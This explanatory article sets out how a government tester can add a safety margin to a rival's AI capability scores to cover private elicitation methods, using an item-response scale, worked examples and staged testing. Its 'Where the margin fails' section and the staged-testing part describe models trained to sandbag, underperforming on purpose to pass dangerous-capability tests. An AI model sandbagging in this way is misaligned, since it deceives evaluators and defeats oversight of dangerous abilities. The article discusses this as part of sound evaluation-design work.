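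The gap depends on which public method the tester starts from. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a claim about a model's abilities is really about a testing configuration if it doesn't say how those abilities were elicited. So the tester has to give the rival's model the same scaffold, prompts and token budget it used to measure the gap.

The safety margin also needs a suitable unit. Percentage points work poorly because the same gain can't be added to every score. A method that raises one model's score from 30% to 55% can't raise another's from 90% to 115%.

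### CAISI's scoring scale

CAISI uses a scale that avoids this problem. It comes from item response theory, a method originally developed for exams, in which the pattern of right and wrong answers shows both how able the students are and how hard the questions are. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. A model's chance of solving a task then depends only on its ability minus the task's difficulty:

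P(success) = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability)/400))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. Each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, and each extra 200 by about three. On a task with a difficulty of 1000, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scores 800, would succeed about 24% of the time, and GPT-5.5, which scores 1260, about 82% of the time.

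CAISI calculates overall ability and hacking ability separately. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a model released six months earlier, but about as good at hacking as one released four months earlier. A tester therefore shouldn't add a gap measured on one scale to a score on the other.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester takes an open-weight model and gives it a hundred tasks. The model solves 30% of them with public methods and 55% with private ones. Its odds of success rise from 0.43 (30/70) to 1.22 (55/45), which is 2.85 times higher. On CAISI's scale, the gap is

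400 × log₁₀ 2.85 ≈ 182 points.

Suppose the threshold is 1000 and the rival's model scores 850 with public methods. Adding the margin of 182 gives 1032, so the tester can't clear the model. It would have had to score below 818 to be cleared.

This conversion is exact only if the tasks are equally difficult. If half of them are 400 points harder than the rest, the same rise from 30% to 55% means a gap of about 243 points, because the easy tasks have less room for improvement. The tester should therefore calculate the gap from the results on individual tasks, as CAISI does for its scores, rather than from the averages.

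Luck also affects the result. With a hundred tasks and one attempt at each, a simple calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 182 plus or minus about 101 points. A cautious tester might use the top of that range, 283, and clear only models that score below 717. Running each task several times would narrow the range.

The rival's score is also uncertain. CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro's score a range of 28 points either way, which is small compared with the uncertainty in this gap. But a score from a short test, such as the 41-task test UK AISI and CAISI ran on Kimi K3, can be much less certain. If a model solves 30% of a set of equally hard tasks, the range is about 116 points either way with 41 tasks and 44 points with 285.

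### Measuring the gap in private

The tester can measure the gap without the rival watching by using its own country's models, which it knows best and may have full access to. It can do the same with the rival's open-weight models, which are probably more similar to the one it wants to test, especially if they come from the same developer. Chinese testers have fewer good stand-ins for the best American models, so their margins would have to be wider.

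The AI Security Institute's protocol for elicitation experiments would work well for measuring the gap between a tester's private method and the public one. Under it, researchers choose an appropriate baseline, run a pilot study and report negative results as well as positive ones. Here the baseline would be the public method. Negative results matter because a tester that counts only its private method's successes will overestimate the gap.

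The choice of tasks also affects the result. If public methods solve 90 of 100 tasks, the gap is 417 points when private methods solve 99 and 294 points when they solve 98, so a single task changes the gap by more than 120 points. If the public methods solve nothing, the gap is infinite. This would happen with the simulated network attack "The Last Ones", which no model could finish on a small token budget. The AI Security Institute recommends giving partial credit on very hard tasks or splitting them into smaller ones. A tester could count how many steps of the attack a model completes, and use other tasks that both methods solve about half the time.

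Each subject needs its own measurement. The institute has found that a model's performance can vary greatly even between different areas of hacking, and OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity.

Elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models, so a gap of 182 points on one model might be 50 on another and 300 on a third. A cautious tester could measure the gap on several models and use the largest result. If the rival's model were a random draw from the same group as *n* practice models, the chance that its gap is larger than all of theirs would be 1/(*n* + 1). With five practice models, that is about 17%. Reducing it to 5% would take 19 models, and few countries have that many recent models to practise on. The rival's best closed model may also be newer and more capable than any of the practice models, so it isn't a random draw.

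The tester should set a margin before it sees the rival's score. Otherwise it may choose one that gives the answer its government wants. As a similar precaution, the AI Security Institute documents and approves its experiments, and drafts the report, before it begins setting up the model.

### How well the correction predicts

The rule assumes that a better method adds about the same number of points to every model. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption for scaffolds, using public results from coding benchmarks. Its formula is like CAISI's, but it treats an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the language model and one for the scaffold.

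They hid the results for some pairs of model and scaffold, then predicted them from how each had done in other pairings. Given one success and one failure, the predictions ranked the success higher 93% of the time on SWE-Bench Verified and 92% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Predictions based only on how often other agents solved each task did so 85% and 84% of the time. In a related test, Ge and colleagues tried seven other ways of combining the two abilities, including one in which some models benefit more from a good scaffold than others, and none did better than simply adding them.

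Ranking successes above failures is easier, though, than predicting an agent's exact ability. For 30 pairs on SWE-Bench Verified, the predicted ability was off by an average of 0.79 in natural log-odds, or about 137 points on CAISI's scale (0.79 × 400/ln 10). If the tester in the example cleared a model at 992 (810 + 182) and was wrong by that much, the model's true score with private methods could be 1129.

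A tester could probably do better than this with a scaffold it had tried on many models. In a larger analysis by Ge and colleagues, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appeared only once, which made their abilities hard to estimate. In the same analysis, the 15th-best scaffold was about 170 points better than the 15th-worst, so the 182 points in the example are a plausible gap between a good scaffold and a mediocre one.

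However, the study didn't cover fine-tuning, and its formula can't make predictions for a model or scaffold that isn't in the data. Ge and colleagues warn that simple addition may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds. A private scaffold might then improve the tester's own models a lot but do almost nothing for a rival's model trained with a different one.

### The gap in months

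In CAISI's published scores, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 460 points behind GPT-5.5 and about eight months behind the American frontier, so the frontier gained roughly 57 points a month. At that rate, a gap of 182 points equals about three months of progress, and the cautious margin of 283 equals about five.

These figures are only illustrative, because they come from two scores and an approximate date, and they mix subjects in which progress may be faster or slower. But they help show what a tester protects by keeping a method private. If that method gets a result from today's model that a plain test would get from a new model in three months, its owner can see the near future much better than its rival can. For a similar reason, the AI Security Institute thinks elicitation experiments could be a low-cost way to forecast abilities.

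### Where the margin fails

Sandbagging can defeat the correction, because the tester measured the gap on models that weren't sandbagging. Suppose the rival's model would score 850 without sandbagging, but its developer has trained it to score 700. The tester adds 182, gets 882 and clears the model, although it would reach 1032 with the private method. A wider margin doesn't solve this, since the developer can train the model to score even lower.

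The tester therefore needs to check for sandbagging separately before it relies on the margin. Standard fine-tuning is one way to do this and reveals fairly little about the tester's skill. If the rival allows only queries through its own servers and doesn't sell fine-tuning, the tester has much less reason to trust the result.

Margins also go out of date. Newer models generally gain more from large token budgets than older ones, so a gap measured on last year's models may be too small for this year's. The tester's private methods and those of the rival's engineers will also improve. The tester should measure the gap again for each generation of models, and should widen the margin if it wants the result to hold for a year. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of how much wider it should be.

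A tester could respond to this uncertainty with a very wide margin, but it would then fail to clear many harmless models. If a government set a threshold of 1000 on CAISI's overall scale, adding a margin of 182 to DeepSeek V4 Pro's score would give 982, and the model would pass. With a margin of 283, it would fail, and so would GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that scored 749. If the rule flags almost every new model, the tester's government will learn very little from it and may start to ignore it. If the two governments have agreed to restrict models that the tester can't clear, some of the rival's harmless models will be restricted because of the tester's uncertainty.

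### What the rival learns from the margin

If the tester uses the result only for its own defence planning, it doesn't have to mention the margin. But under an agreement that restricts models, the tester would have to justify its decisions. A rival whose model scored 850 will want to know why the model is restricted when the limit is 1000. If the tester says it added 182 points for better elicitation, the rival learns that the tester has a method worth about 182 points, or three months of progress. This is much of what the tester wanted to hide, though the rival still wouldn't know how the method works.

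If the tester refuses to explain, the rival may suspect that it made up the number. The tester could partly address this suspicion by giving the rival a hash of the margin and some random text before the test, then revealing both afterwards. Without the random text, the rival could hash every number up to 1000 and look for a match. The hash would prove that the tester chose the margin before seeing the score, but not that the margin was reasonable, and the rival would still learn the number.

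A better solution is for both governments to agree on a margin in advance and apply it to both countries' models. They could settle on 200 points, for example, to cover elicitation, bad luck and future improvements together, so the number wouldn't reveal how much either side's private methods add. Lowering the limit from 1000 to 800 without a margin would have the same effect. A state that pushed hard for 700 would still give its rival a hint, but the rival couldn't easily tell whether the state had better methods or was more worried about the danger.

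Even friendly evaluators have to balance explaining their results against keeping their methods secret. In 2024 the AI Security Institute wrote that it needed to work out with companies how much to share so that they could trust its results "without revealing our full testing methodology".

### Testing in stages

A tester doesn't have to choose between public and private methods before it begins. It can start with public ones and use stronger ones only if the result is close to the threshold. The AI Security Institute's three tiers of testing work this way. As it described them in 2024, worrying results at one tier trigger the next:

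| Tier | What the testers do | Time for the tests | When they use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests in many areas | A few days | To find possible problems quickly |
| Standard | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies and some work by outside experts | One to two weeks | If light tests suggest that a dangerous ability has grown beyond that of earlier models |
| Elevated | Extensive expert testing, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps people | Several weeks | If abilities have jumped or the standard tests give worrying results |

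The institute designed these tiers to save time, but a state could use the same structure to protect its methods. In the worked example, a model that scores below 818 with public methods passes, and one that scores 1000 or more has already reached the threshold, so neither needs a private method. Only a score from 818 up to 1000 leaves it unclear whether the model has reached the threshold. If a rival's best models improve by about 57 points a month, they will pass through that range in about three months, so perhaps only one or two of the rival's releases would fall inside it.

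For those models, the tester can first try stronger methods that it wouldn't mind revealing, such as a larger token budget and standard fine-tuning. Suppose these methods added 122 of the 182 points on the practice models, leaving 60 for the private method. If they raise the rival's model from 850 to 920, the tester adds 60 for the private method, gets 980 and clears the model. If they raise it to 972, as the practice models suggest, the total is still 1032. The tester then has to decide whether to use the private method, ask for a sealed test or treat the model as dangerous.

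If the state does use the private method, it won't need many tasks. In the coding study by Ge and colleagues, results on about ten random tasks estimated an agent's ability as well as the prediction from its model and scaffold did. After about 40 tasks, the prediction no longer helped. But using fewer tasks protects the method only a little, because a rival watching the test may learn how the method works from the first task.

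Testing in stages also has a weakness. A model that does badly in the first stage never reaches the second, so a developer that wants to hide an ability only has to make the model do badly on the weakest test. Testing a random sample of low-scoring models more deeply would make this riskier for the developer.

If a tester moves to the second stage only when a model scores near the threshold, the rival can infer from the move that its model did so. The rival could also narrow down the safety margin by submitting several versions of the model. If it knows that the threshold is 1000, and a version that scores 810 passes but one that scores 830 leads to more tests, it can tell that the margin is between 170 and 190 points.

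Random testing helps here too. Suppose 10% of models score near the threshold and the tester examines all of them more deeply, along with a random 20% of the rest. Then only about 36% of second-stage models are near the threshold (0.10/0.28), so the rival learns much less from any one decision. But the tester then has to use its second-stage methods on 28% of models instead of 10%. This is acceptable for large token budgets and standard fine-tuning, which the tester could reasonably use on every model if it had the time and access. It makes little sense for a private method, because each extra test gives the rival another chance to learn how the method works.
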